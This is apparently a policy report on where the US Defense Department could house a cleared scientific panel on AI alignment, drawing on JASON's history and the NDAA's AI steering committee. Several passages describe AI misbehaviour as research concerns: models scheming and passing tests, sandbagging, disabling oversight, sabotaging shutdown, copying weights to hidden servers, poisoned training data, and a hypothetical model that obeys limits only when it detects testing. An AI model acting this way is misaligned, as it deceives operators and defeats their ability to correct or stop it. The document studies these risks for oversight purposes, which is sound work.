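# Where in the Defense Department to Place an Advisory Body on AI Alignment

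## The proposed panel and the offices that could house it

The US Defense Department gets much of its scientific advice from part-time advisers, such as professors, engineers and retired executives, who study a question and write a report. Some proposals would add a standing panel of outside scientists with security clearances. The panel would advise the department on AI alignment (whether AI systems pursue the aims people intend for them) and on the risk of losing control of advanced AI. No such panel exists yet.

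Four offices could plausibly house the panel. It could report to the Secretary of Defense or work for the Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering (the research undersecretary), who is also the department's chief technology officer. It could also join the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research through fixed-term programs, or the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which runs the department's adoption of AI.

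Two recent name changes can confuse readers of the documents. Since September 2025 the Defense Department has used "Department of War" as a secondary title, and officials and reporters use both. On November 13, 2026 it renamed the CDAO the Super Intelligence Office, according to Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026), after President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, pointed out that the order does not change existing AI regulations or mark a new technical milestone. The office's programs continue, and the laws that give it duties still use the name CDAO.

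### What the panel would look at

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers and operators intend, but those two groups do not always want the same thing. In *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, Pistillo and Stix (2025) give the example of a model that its developer trained to safeguard privacy and that the government then wants to use for intelligence gathering. If an analyst asked that model to summarize intercepted messages, it might silently leave out half the names. It would be doing what its developer wanted, but it would be misaligned from the analyst's point of view, and the analyst would have no way of knowing.

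An enemy can also cause misalignment. Pistillo and Stix note that insiders or state-backed groups could poison a model's training data so that it misbehaves when they want it to. The researchers use "scheming" to mean that a model pursues misaligned aims while hiding those aims or its real abilities. An ordinary testing office may not be enough, because a model that is good at scheming will also do well on tests.

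Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, an AI agent with administrator rights on a military network could copy itself onto servers its operators do not know about, and the copies would keep running after the operators switched off the original. Pistillo and Stix cite controlled simulations in which models showed similar behavior, trying to sabotage their own shutdown mechanism or to copy their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to servers that appeared to be outside the test.

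Published definitions of loss of control differ, and the choice among them would decide how much the panel had to report. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) applies the term to AI systems operating outside anyone's control, where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) explicitly includes cases where people passively cede control. In *AI Loss of Control Risk*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026) define it as a system straying so far from its authorized limits that its human operator can no longer prevent, constrain or reverse the result. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) distinguishes three degrees. "Deviation" causes some harm but falls short of a national-level event, "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but not impossible to contain, and "strict"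 loss of control means human extinction.

The operator's definition of loss of control suits a military adviser better than the strict one because it includes a single command losing control of a single agent. Under the strict definition, a panel would have nothing to report until it was too late for its advice to help.

Experts disagree about how likely the severe cases are, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* acknowledges. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 percent chance of the worst case should be enough to make loss of control a national security priority. Their argument rests on how bad the outcome would be, and the 5 percent is an illustration rather than an estimate. The panel's members would probably disagree about the likelihood too, so the department should expect dissents in the panel's reports.

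### Why the members would need clearances

A security clearance is the government's formal decision that a person may have access to classified information up to a certain level (confidential, secret or top secret). One reason the panel needs clearances is to study the models themselves. In June and July 2025 the department signed prototype agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. Pistillo and Stix note that the companies were to develop custom versions for classified environments, in part by training them further on the department's own data (fine-tuning). Further training can change how a model behaves, so a scientist without a clearance could test the public version extensively and still not know how the custom one behaves.

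Test results raise the same problem. Pistillo and Stix want the department to test for eight behaviors, among them disabling oversight, underperforming on purpose ("sandbagging"), secretly gaining access to restricted tools, and lying. They would run the tests first in controlled settings and then in realistic operations, moving from low stakes and unclassified information to higher stakes, so the later results would describe real military work. Congress has ordered some of the groundwork in Section 1533 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which requires a team led by the head of the CDAO to write a standard framework for assessing the models the department uses (Apollo Research, *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act*, 2025). The panel should therefore have something to read, and it would ask the CDAO for it first.

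Incident reports would probably be the most useful material, since they record what a model did outside testing. They are also the hardest to get, because a report on what went wrong in an operation reveals details of the operation itself.

A clearance alone does not give someone access to these files. Whoever holds the information must also decide that the reader needs to know it, and the most closely held programs have their own access lists. A panel of fully cleared scientists could still be refused. Its access would depend a good deal on how much influence its host office had with the commands and military services that keep the records.

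Finding suitable members would also be difficult. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a similar but more powerful body, a board of technical experts to oversee a hypothetical government project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive area. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating machine-learning publications as proof that someone can judge catastrophic risk, and cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the field. She recommends looking instead to independent research groups such as METR and Redwood Research, and to people with experience testing defense technology. Without an agreed credential, whoever appoints the members has a large influence on what the panel is likely to conclude.

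### Three legal forms

The federal advisory committee is the most public of the available forms. It is a chartered group with outside members that advises an agency under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972. The Science, Technology and Innovation Board (STIB), which the department formed in 2026 from two older boards, is one such committee. The agency must file a charter before the committee meets and must balance the membership among points of view. A designated federal official calls or approves every meeting, approves the agenda and can adjourn the session. The agency announces meetings in the Federal Register and opens them to the public, unless it closes them for a recognized reason such as classified content. The charter lapses after two years unless the agency renews it.

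A panel on classified AI would lose most of that openness because nearly every meeting would be closed. Outsiders would still get the charter, the list of members, the meeting notices and a yearly summary of what the committee did in its closed meetings. This limited record is enough for a congressional staffer or a reporter to notice that a committee has stopped meeting.

In a contract panel, the department pays a nonprofit organization to recruit and manage a group of experts. The best-known example is JASON, a group of academic scientists that the MITRE Corporation managed as of 2020 (Federation of American Scientists, 2020). Courts have generally held that the Act does not cover such groups as long as the agency does not manage them itself, so they need no charter, public notice or balanced membership. The manager or the group itself chooses the members, which gives some protection against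 a sponsor (the office that commissions and pays for the work) that would like friendlier ones.

Federally funded research centers, nonprofits such as MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses, could manage such a panel. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* includes a proposal to use these centers as independent assessors of AI models. Under the proposal's reasoning, their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they would judge. This is a good answer to worries about the AI companies' influence but does nothing about the sponsor's, since the sponsor chooses what a contract panel studies and can end its work by ordering no more studies.

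The remaining form is an internal committee of officials. The Act exempts groups whose members are all full-time or permanent part-time federal employees, so such a committee can meet without notice and publish nothing. Its main advantage is that its members can have the authority to act. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that the Deputy Secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff co-chair the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which Congress ordered in the same authorization act. Officials at that level command budgets and forces. But a panel of outside scientists cannot take this form, because all its members would have to be federal employees. An internal committee could instead receive the panel's reports, or the department could hire the scientists and lose much of the independence it wanted them for.

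Choosing one of these forms does not determine which office houses the panel, because a chartered committee or a contract panel could work for the Secretary, DARPA or any office in between.

### The chain of command

Secretary Pete Hegseth heads the department. Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ranks second, and the deputy traditionally manages the department day to day. Emil Michael, the research undersecretary, ranks below Feinberg and oversees the CDAO and DARPA.

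The CDAO's predecessor, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, started in 2018 under the department's chief information officer. In December 2021 Kathleen Hicks, then Deputy Secretary, replaced it with the CDAO and had the new office report directly to the Deputy Secretary. In a memo of August 14, 2025, Feinberg moved the CDAO under the research undersecretary with immediate effect. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) calls the move "an effective demotion".

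People who knew the office disagreed about what the move meant. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the predecessor center, told Breaking Defense that troops would take it as a sign that AI was not a priority (*Pentagon moves AI office under R&D, raising fears it’s ‘demoting AI’*). A defense official told the same outlet that the change would add no layers of review. In its announcement, *CDAO Re-alignment to USD(R&E) Accelerates AI Transformation at DoD* (2025), the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office predicted faster adoption across the department. The whole argument was about speed and did not cover how bad news would reach senior leaders. The effect on that is fairly plain, because an AI chief who could once take a warning straight to the Deputy Secretary now has to convince a superior first.

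Hegseth tightened the arrangement on January 9, 2026, with the Department of War memorandum *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026). He made the research undersecretary the department's only chief technology officer and replaced three coordinating councils with a new group chaired by Michael. He also put Michael in charge of an "innovation ecosystem" of six organizations: the CDAO, DARPA, the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Strategic Capabilities Office, the Office of Strategic Capital and the Test Resource Management Center. Michael reviews each of them once a year to make sure that it "earns its place through demonstrated impact on warfighting advantage". That standard would be awkward for any office hosting a panel whose most useful advice might be to wait.

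DIU, which helps the military buy commercial technology, is the exception in this group because its director reports to the Secretary, although Michael supervises its administration, resources and planning. DefenseScoop's *‘Accelerate like hell’* (2026) reported in January that the director would keep reporting directly to the Secretary after the reorganization. This was still the arrangement in October, when Travis Metz became acting director and began reporting to Hegseth, according to Vincent's *Travis Metz to lead DIU as Owen West takes ‘leave of absence’* (2026).

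The difference comes from statute. DIU once reported to the research undersecretary too, and senior defense officials reportedly complained that this "impeded its influence". Congress then wrote into the authorization act for fiscal 2024 that the director reports to the Secretary "without intervening authority". By contrast, a January 2025 memo made the director of the Strategic Capabilities Office one of the department's principal staff assistants, and Hegseth withdrew that status by memo a year later. He left in place the office's statutory ties to the Deputy Secretary. Status granted by memo can be withdrawn the same way, as had happened to the CDAO in August 2025.

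Three of the four possible homes (the research undersecretary's own office, DARPA and the CDAO) answer to Emil Michael. The choice among them still matters, because it would settle who reads the panel's drafts first and how close the panel is to the data. DARPA and the CDAO also have their own directors, and Hegseth's memorandum promises "operational independence" to the organizations that build things. But in all three cases, a finding that the host office disputes would go to Michael. The larger decision is whether the panel should sit under him or report to the Secretary, and if it reports to the Secretary, whether a memo or a statute should put it there.

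### Four questions for every placement

It helps to ask the same four questions about any office that might house the panel, because an organization chart shows who outranks whom but not whether a warning would reach decision-makers.

- Who commissions the work? A panel that may study only what its sponsor asks about will not find a problem its sponsor would rather not look for. It matters whether the panel can open an inquiry on its own, and whether anyone besides the sponsor can request one.

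- What can the panel see? Clearances set the outer limit, and the need-to-know decisions of other offices set the real one. A panel that gets test summaries but no incident reports knows what the testers knew and little more.

- Who must answer its findings? Ordinary advisory bodies can only hope for a reply. Congress gave more to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees nuclear weapons facilities. The Energy Department must let the board in and must respond to its recommendations, though it need not accept them. Hastings-Woodhouse would go further and have Congress give the AGI board binding authority over the training of large models and some of their uses. The Manhattan Project is the cautionary case. Its Interim Committee heard advice from four physicists who were not full members and whose recommendations bound nobody.

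- Who can end it? A charter can lapse, a sponsor can decline to renew a contract, and an official can cancel a memo. Ending a panel that Congress has written into law takes another act of Congress, although a panel without money or meetings can exist in law and do nothing.

The public cannot always find out who the relevant officials are. In late November 2026, the CDAO's leadership page named only the head of the office, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes, though earlier versions had named more people. Pentagon spokespeople would not tell Vincent who was running the Maven Smart System, the department's main AI platform for command and control.

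### The sample warning

A fair way to compare placements is to trace the same hypothetical warning through different offices. Suppose a company has released a new model, and the department is about to put it into use everywhere, as Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for an "AI-first" force encourages. The panel compares the model's test records with logs and incident reports from a few offices already trying it. It finds that the model keeps to its operators' limits when it detects that it is being tested, but otherwise opens files and uses tools that they have put off limits.

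According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, some models can already tell an evaluation from real use and change their behavior to match. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also list this ability among documented findings.

This warning is hard to deliver because the officials who approved the model can produce clean test results, and the panel has to explain that its finding predicts those results. The officials could fairly reply that some of the incidents may come from a badly configured account or from limits that the operators wrote unclearly. With only a handful of logs, the panel cannot always distinguish those cases from a model that behaves differently when it is under observation. Settling the point may require examining the model's inner workings. Apollo Research has argued that evaluators need this "white-box" access because models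 can recognize a test. The panel would then be asking for access that its clearances and host office might not be able to provide, since the developer controls the model.

An agreed scale of seriousness would not end the dispute either. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues propose warning levels from 0 to 5, modeled on those that intelligence agencies use for military threats. Signs that appear only in research or controlled testing belong at level 1, and isolated incidents in real use belong at level 2, so the sample warning is a 2. But their description of level 4 includes "evidence of strategic concealment", and a model that behaves only when it detects a test comes close to that. An official who wants to go ahead and a scientist who wants to stop could both find support in the framework.

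## What happened to JASON under successive Pentagon sponsors

The Defense Department has never housed an alignment panel, so evidence about where to put one has to come from panels on other subjects. JASON, the contract panel of academic scientists, offers the most. For more than sixty years it has kept roughly the same form and the same way of choosing members, while its main sponsor changed three times and it twice came close to shutting down. If the host office affects a panel's survival or candor, JASON's history is a good place to look for evidence.

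About twenty atomic physicists formed JASON in January 1960 to advise the government on nuclear matters (Finkbeiner 2011, *JASON past, present, and future*). Members hold top-secret clearances and spend about six weeks each summer in La Jolla, California, working on technical questions from government agencies. Only JASON's leaders can invite someone to join. The group accepts questions that are specific and answerable, and does not advise on policy.

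One office, the sponsor, holds the main contract with the nonprofit that manages JASON. Another agency that wants a study adds a task order, in effect a small contract of its own, to the main one, as an official explained to Aftergood (2019) in *Pentagon Cancels Contract for JASON Advisory Panel*. The sponsor therefore controls a contract that all the other customers depend on.

JASON cannot start a study on its own, so its members could look into the sample warning only if an agency ordered and paid for the work. Nobody has to reply to their reports. Finkbeiner found that the group does not formally track what becomes of its studies and that most of them disappear into classified programs. Congress has occasionally made up for this by refusing to renew a program's funding until JASON has reviewed it.

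### The quarrel with DARPA, 2001–2002

DARPA had funded much of JASON's work for 42 years when, in late 2001, it insisted that the group admit two Silicon Valley executives and an engineer, according to Physics Today's *JASON Courts New Sponsor after DARPA Cancels Contract* (2002). JASON's members refused because they thought the three fell short of the group's standards. *Pentagon alienating elite science advisers* (Puzzanghera, 2002) reported that these included significant research, a tenured post at a research university and a commitment to the long summer session. DARPA pointed out that it supplied nearly half of JASON's budget and was its channel to its other customers. JASON still refused, and DARPA withdrew its $1.5 million a year.

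DARPA gave a different reason in public. Its director, Tony Tether, declined to comment, but a spokesperson told Puzzanghera that technology development had moved toward information technology since the Cold War and that JASON had chosen to remain a physics group. JASON's members said this was wrong. Nearly 40 percent of them had doctorates in fields other than physics, and the group had written ten reports on biological questions between 1997 and 2001.

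Several members told Physics Today that DARPA wanted some control over their agenda. Others suspected a political motive, because JASON's findings conflicted with the Bush administration's positions on missile defense and the possible need to resume nuclear testing. In a letter reproduced in AIP's *Rep. Holt Expresses Concern Over DOD Decision to Disband JASON* (2002), Representative Rush Holt argued that letting the department pick members would compromise the group's objectivity whatever the motive.

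The political explanation fits the facts poorly. President Bush's science adviser, John Marburger, publicly praised JASON during the dispute. Finkbeiner describes a polite note in which the office of the Secretary of Defense asked the research and engineering office, which sits just above DARPA, to "see if it makes sense to retain them". The research office decided it did. On May 10, 2002, it signed a $3.3 million contract that ran to the end of the year, again with MITRE as manager, according to Physics Today's *JASON Back in Business with New Defense Contract* (2002). The summer session began about a month later.

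DARPA had a point about expertise, though, and it applies to an alignment panel. Many people who study how AI models deceive their testers work at companies or small nonprofits and are not professors. JASON's 2002 standards would have excluded nearly all of them. If a panel picks its own members, its founders decide who counts as an expert, and no outsider can correct a definition that is too narrow.

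### The research office and the 2017 study of AI

JASON stayed with the research office for the next 17 years. The office had several titles in that time, and its head is now the research undersecretary. The arrangement worked well enough that Finkbeiner wrote in 2011 that JASON's position "now seems secure". The group had more requests than it could accept.

The office also acted on unfavorable advice from JASON, canceling an army program to develop a rail gun, which fires projectiles with electric current instead of explosives. JASON had found that the gun would outperform ordinary artillery but that nobody could make it small enough for a tank. Sponsors told Finkbeiner that they don't ask JASON unless they really want the answer. One compared giving the group an unworkable technology to throwing raw meat to a lion.

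That makes JASON useful to an official who already has doubts, but gives one who is keen to put a new AI model into service no reason to consult it.

In 2016 the research office asked JASON about AGI. JASON responded with *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), an unclassified study that the Federation of American Scientists (2017) publicized. JASON's members dismissed the claims of existential risk, writing that to most computer scientists such claims "seem at best uninformed". They argued that the claims came from dire predictions about AGI, which they considered one small area of AI research. They saw a revolution in deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, but no sign of a similar one in AGI. They advised the department to keep its AGI research "modest".

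Motherboard's headline, *Elite Scientists Have Told the Pentagon That AI Won't Threaten Humanity*, goes further than JASON did. The members were describing the research of 2016, and they supported their judgment by citing an outside panel of AI researchers, which had concluded that machines with long-term goals of their own were unlikely "in the near future".

JASON still got the timing badly wrong. It expected deep learning to affect AGI "only modestly", but within a decade deep learning had produced the general-purpose models that the department now buys.

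The same study was much better on reliability. Its members explained that a neural network's behavior depends on millions or billions of learned numbers, so nobody can know how it will respond to every possible input. In their example, a network correctly identified a photograph of a panda. When researchers added a faint pattern that looked like random noise, the network classified the picture as a gibbon with 99.3 percent confidence, although a person would still see a panda. The members wrote that such mistakes might be tolerable in some commercial products but probably not in military ones. They wanted the department's testers to look for failures outside the range of expected behavior, and they urged the department to help turn AI into a proper engineering discipline.

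The research office had also asked about an open letter in which leading scientists raised concerns about AI, including whether people could trust these systems and verify that they would do what people wanted. JASON's members answered that verification was "at present, immature". That is close to the problem in the sample warning, so the members who dismissed existential risk had also described one of the main technical reasons to worry about it.

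Pressure from the sponsor does not explain the mistake. The research office was enthusiastic, writing in its request that "we must develop the science base for general machine intelligence", but JASON was independent enough to tell it that the breakthroughs it was hoping for had not happened.

The briefings are a likelier source of the study's views. The program manager at the research office arranged three days of them in June and July 2016, and most of the 17 speakers were academics or government researchers. One was Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who had publicly urged research on keeping advanced AI under human control. The members came away with the prevailing opinion of the field, which was too cautious about the prospects of general AI and too hopeful about self-driving cars. The study described the cars as limited more by policy than by technology.

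Independence protects a panel from pressure to please its sponsor, but not from an opinion its members share with everyone they consult. A panel recruited for its interest in loss of control would probably lean the other way, and it would have just as much need for briefers who disagree with it.

### The contract that lapsed in 2019

JASON's main contract was due to expire on March 31, 2019. According to the official who spoke to Aftergood, the department started a competition for a new five-year contract of the same kind in November 2018 and planned to announce the winner in mid-March. On March 28, it canceled the competition. It offered instead to pay for a single study, without the structure that let other agencies order their own studies.

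JASON's other customers learned of the termination late. At a House hearing in April, Lisa Gordon-Hagerty, who ran the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that looks after nuclear weapons, was questioned by Representative Jim Cooper. He asked whether she knew about the termination, and she answered that she knew "something was going on", according to Defense One's *The Pentagon Is Killing a Key Independent-Research Program* (2019). The NNSA was trying to commission two JASON reports at the time, and the termination left their future uncertain.

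The research office refused to discuss the matter with Aftergood, but a Pentagon spokesperson, Heather Babb, told Defense News that the office's requirements had changed and it now needed one study rather than several. She said that ending the open-ended contract made "the most economic sense" and that the department remained committed to independent technical advice.

Aftergood, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists, saw the threat to close JASON as part of a wider effort by federal agencies to limit independent advice. The Navy had recently abolished its own 73-year-old research advisory committee. Aftergood also speculated, in Physics World's *Last-minute intervention saves JASON government advisory panel from closure* (2019), that JASON's disagreements with government policy had played a role.

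Not everyone thought the loss was serious. Loren DeJonge Schulman, a former Pentagon and National Security Council staffer, told Defense News it was worth asking who had used JASON and whether policymakers could understand its work. A former intelligence official told the same outlet that the one JASON study they had come across in more than a decade "didn't really represent reality", and saw no sinister motive in the cancellation. *Pentagon's Jason group is not worth mourning* (Defense News, 2019) also argues that the loss did no great harm. JASON's own chair, Russell Hemley, declined to blame politics when he spoke to the watchdog group POGO for its *JASON and the Bureaucrats*.

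### The rescue and the move to the acquisition office

The NNSA stepped in on April 25 with an eight-month contract much like the one the department had dropped. It started on June 1, which gave JASON until the end of January 2020 to find a permanent sponsor. The NNSA told POGO that a gap could harm the studies JASON was doing or planning for the NNSA and other agencies.

On May 3 a bipartisan group of senators and representatives asked the acting Secretary of Defense to find JASON a long-term home. They suggested the research office, the NNSA or another office, such as that of the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, who oversees buying and maintaining weapons. The Federation of American Scientists said it would be pointless to force JASON on the research office if the office's leaders had no interest in the work.

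Congress chose the acquisition office to sponsor JASON. The House bill required the Secretary, acting through the acquisition undersecretary, to seek a contract to support JASON, while the Senate bill had no similar provision. In U.S. Congress' *Conference report to Accompany S. 1790* (2019), negotiators for the two chambers kept the requirement in modified form. They expected a single agreement that could cover many studies and that other federal agencies could use, like the one the research office had ended in March.

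Congress also told the department to engage JASON "on an ongoing basis" on science, technology and national security, "including methods to defeat existential and technologically-amplified threats". That last phrase would suit an alignment panel well. But the department requested no money for JASON in its next budget, the Federation of American Scientists reported in December 2020, and the House added $3 million for overhead.

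The act also named subjects for study, including the military's electronic warfare programs and the options for replacing the W78 nuclear warhead, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Naming subjects is a stronger instruction than the phrase about existential threats, because JASON cannot begin until someone writes a question and a task order.

In early 2021 the department awarded MITRE a new contract worth up to $46,980,753. Defense Daily's *Contract Award MITRE Corp* names the acquisition undersecretary's office as the one MITRE would support. HigherGov, a website that tracks federal contracts, lists MITRE as the only bidder in *HQ003421D0010*. The page gives only a sample of the study subjects, which includes space architecture, sensors and the aging of plutonium but not AI.

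By March 2026, agencies had committed 98 percent of the contract's maximum, or about $9 million a year. JASON had cost about $7 million a year in 2019, so spending roughly kept up with inflation.

The department extended the deadline for new orders from March 31 to August 27, 2026, and on May 21 it began searching for a successor. According to HigherGov's *Sources Sought for JASON Recompete*, it wanted an organization to manage a group of about 70 scholars. It planned to limit the competition to federally funded research centers and university-affiliated research centers because it needed "unbiased research".

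As far as public records show, the department had not announced a winner for the new contract by early December 2026. The situation looks different from 2019 because the program has money to continue. In March the department placed a one-year order for managing JASON, worth up to $7.0 million and running to February 28, 2027, according to HigherGov's *HQ003421D0010-HQ003426FE078* (2026). Unless the department has extended the August deadline again, agencies cannot order new studies through the old contract, so anyone who wants JASON to study an AI model this winter might have to wait for the new one.

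### Whether the sponsor's office caused the breaks

Two breaks in six decades is a small sample, and other things changed along with the sponsor. In 2019 the department cited cost, but the sums do not support that explanation well. The whole program used about a hundred-thousandth of a $700 billion budget. Other agencies paid for their own studies, so the sponsor's unavoidable share was probably closer to the $3 million that the House later added for overhead.

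A more believable version of the cost argument is that the sponsor pays to keep the group running, while much of the benefit goes to the nuclear weapons agency, the intelligence agencies and others. A head of research who ordered one study a year could reasonably wonder why his office should pay the overhead for everyone else's. The same problem would arise in any office that paid the overhead for a panel with many customers, even if its head supported the panel.

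Falling demand is an even weaker explanation. JASON had about 15 studies in hand in the summer of 2002 and was producing 12 to 15 reports a year in 2019. The research office may well have needed only one study, as Babb said, but that spring the NNSA alone had three under way or planned, on cybersecurity, the detection of nuclear explosions and plutonium.

The officials in charge explain more of JASON's troubles than the offices that sponsored it. Tether took over DARPA in 2001 and was fighting with JASON by the end of that year. Michael Griffin became research undersecretary in early 2018, and the contract lapsed 13 months later. Gizmodo's *Pentagon Pulls Funding for Team of Academics* (2019) cites *Science* as naming him the likely force behind the decision, and the Federation of American Scientists later said outright that he had refused to renew the sponsorship. The research office had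 saved JASON in 2002 and kept it for 17 years under a series of other leaders, so the post itself did not make officials hostile to JASON.

JASON's survival depended both on the personalities of its sponsors and on its placement, which determined who could end the arrangement. The heads of its sponsoring offices could do so on their own authority, without a vote, a hearing or a published reason. Over a few decades, such an office is likely to get at least one leader who does not want the panel.

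JASON's place in the Pentagon also affected who could rescue it. In 2002 help came from above DARPA, when the Secretary's office asked a question and the research office had the money to act on the answer. In 2019 the office opposed to JASON was higher up, and help came from another department and then from Congress. An alignment panel at DARPA could still appeal to the research undersecretary, as JASON did. A panel working directly for the undersecretary would have to persuade the Deputy Secretary or the Secretary to overrule him, or seek help outside the Pentagon.

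JASON has never worked directly for the Secretary's own staff or for the CDAO, so its experience offers little evidence about those two of the four possible homes. Its history suggests that the wording of the contract can matter as much as the office that signs it. The NNSA acted within a month because it had studies of its own to lose. An alignment panel that only one office could commission would have no such customer. If the NNSA and the intelligence agencies could also commission its work, they would have a reason to object when its sponsor tried to let the contract lapse.

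## Under the Secretary: the steering committee Congress created

Only Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg and Secretary Pete Hegseth stand between Emil Michael and the President. To reach someone above Michael, a panel has to work for one of them and be placed with his immediate staff. Belonging to the Office of the Secretary of Defense isn't enough, because that office formally includes the undersecretaries, so a panel there could still answer to Michael.

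Those two can stop a deployment. Feinberg could order the CDAO to withdraw a model or limit what AI agents may do, and he could overrule an undersecretary who objected. The department has a formal version of this power for autonomous weapons. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before development and three must approve it before use, and only the Deputy Secretary can waive the process when a military need is urgent (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold 2026, *The NDAA*). A general-purpose model that staff use for planning or office work is not a weapon, so it does not go through this process, and stopping one depends on someone senior deciding to do so.

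The disadvantage of this placement is that the panel would get little of the leadership's attention. Feinberg and Hegseth run an organization of about three million people, and for part of 2026 they were also running a military campaign against Iran. An assistant with a dozen other subjects to follow and little background in machine learning would probably be the one reading the panel's work day to day. At DARPA or the CDAO, someone nearby would understand the technical argument.

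The two leaders also favor rapid AI adoption. Hegseth wrote the January 2026 strategy, and Vincent credits much of this year's growth in the Maven Smart System to a directive from the department's leadership. A panel at this level would sit above the offices that carry out rapid adoption, but it would advise the leaders who ordered that adoption.

Its position would also be vulnerable to each change of leadership. Feinberg needed only a memo to take away the CDAO's direct line to the Deputy Secretary, even though the head of the CDAO had a staff, a budget and programs that the military services relied on. A group of part-time scientists would have much less to bargain with.

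### Who sits on the committee and what it must do

Congress has already ordered the Secretary to establish one AI body at this level, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, by April 1, 2026. The order is in Section 1535 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, as *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025).

The law names thirteen members. Feinberg and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are co-chairs. The second-ranking officers of the Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, Space Force and National Guard Bureau also have seats. The others are the undersecretaries for acquisition, research, intelligence and the budget, and the head of the CDAO. Hegseth may add representatives of the military departments, "innovation centers" and other parts of the department.

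Surprisingly, Congress named no seat for the undersecretary for policy, who must approve autonomous weapons. It also named none for the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office oversees realistic testing of weapons, or for any commander of forces in the field. Hegseth could add all of them. He has less room to add outside scientists, because the open categories cover parts of the department. He might be able to add them under "innovation centers", since Congress defined an innovation ecosystem to include academic and private institutions. But the committee would lose its exemption from the Federal Advisory Committee Act if it gave a professor a seat.

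The committee has six duties. The members must:

- write a "proactive policy" for evaluating, adopting and governing AI systems more advanced than any that exist, including systems that approach or achieve AGI, and for reducing their risks;
- forecast which models and supporting technologies could lead to AGI, from AI agents to chips modeled on the brain;
- assess where adversaries are heading with AI, including any pursuit of AGI;
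- analyze how advanced or general-purpose AI would affect the department's networks, training, doctrine and commanders;
- develop a strategy for "risk-informed" adoption and oversight, with guardrails, resource needs and measurable goals;
- study the threat from adversaries' use of advanced AI and prepare defenses against it.

The strategy is the committee duty closest to an alignment panel's subject. It must include an assessment of how AI may affect commanders, including "the capability for humans to override artificial intelligence" by technical, policy or operational means. Apollo Research connects this clause to the department's older principle of governability, that people should be able to disengage or switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. Apollo judged that section 1535 could be "highly consequential" for AI security.

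The law requires the members to assess whether people can override AI, but it does not require that people be able to. The guardrails must preserve human decision-making only "to the extent practical". The term "loss of control" does not appear in the section, although Representative Foushee used it in a June 2026 proposal, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026).

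In a warning like the sample, a panel would do well to cite the duties on operational effects and on strategy, because they cover "advanced or general purpose" AI, which plainly includes the models now in use. The "proactive policy" concerns systems more advanced than any existing one, so an official could argue that it doesn't apply to a model already on the market.

### How the Senate bill changed

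The committee grew out of *S. 2604* (U.S. Senate, 2025), a bill that Senator Mike Rounds introduced on July 31, 2025. The law kept the bill's members, co-chairs, report deadline and end date but changed the committee's work a good deal.

| | Rounds's bill, July 2025 | Section 1535, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee | Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee |
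| Definition of AGI | Systems with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks | None |
| Duties | Five | Six, with a new one on evaluation, governance and risk |
| Guardrails | Ethical and policy | Ethical, policy and technical, to keep appropriate human decision-making and prevent misuse |
| Human override of AI | Not mentioned | Members must assess it |
| Resources | Includes purchase commitments, loans and loan guarantees | Broad needs for funding, people and infrastructure |
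| Meetings | No minimum | At least one every three months |

Rounds's strategy was mostly about how the department would acquire AGI and pay for it. By December the strategy also had to cover governance and oversight, which gives an alignment panel a role.

The final text leaves AGI undefined, as Kraus (2026) points out in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*. Without the dropped definition, the committee can decide for itself whether today's models "approach" AGI, and members who wanted it to do little could decide that none do.

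### Whether the committee has met

Congress gave the committee no staff or budget, so its members must borrow both from their own offices. In their assessment for the Institute for Law and AI, Basumallik and his coauthors write that the committee could force a department full of competing priorities to prepare for advanced AI. They note that the department has used similar committees to spur action on software modernization and autonomous systems. But they also write that the committee's busy members could hand the work to subordinates, who would write a report that satisfies Congress and leave the hard disagreements for later.

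The law makes the weaker outcome easy. The committee must meet once a quarter, and Feinberg must send Congress a report on its findings by January 31, 2027. He must publish the unclassified part and may put the rest in a classified annex. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that the committee might meet only three or four times before the report is due. The committee then continues until December 31, 2027, but doesn't have to produce another report. They suggest that Congress use letters, hearings and briefing requests to get some value from those eleven months.

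As of June 30, 2026, Basumallik and colleagues found no public material showing whether the department had set up the committee by the April deadline or whether the committee had met. Public information still had not settled the question by early December. Basumallik and colleagues caution that this lack of information need not be alarming, because the department is not required to announce either event. The section 1533 assessment team, by contrast, must brief Congress within 30 days of each major milestone.

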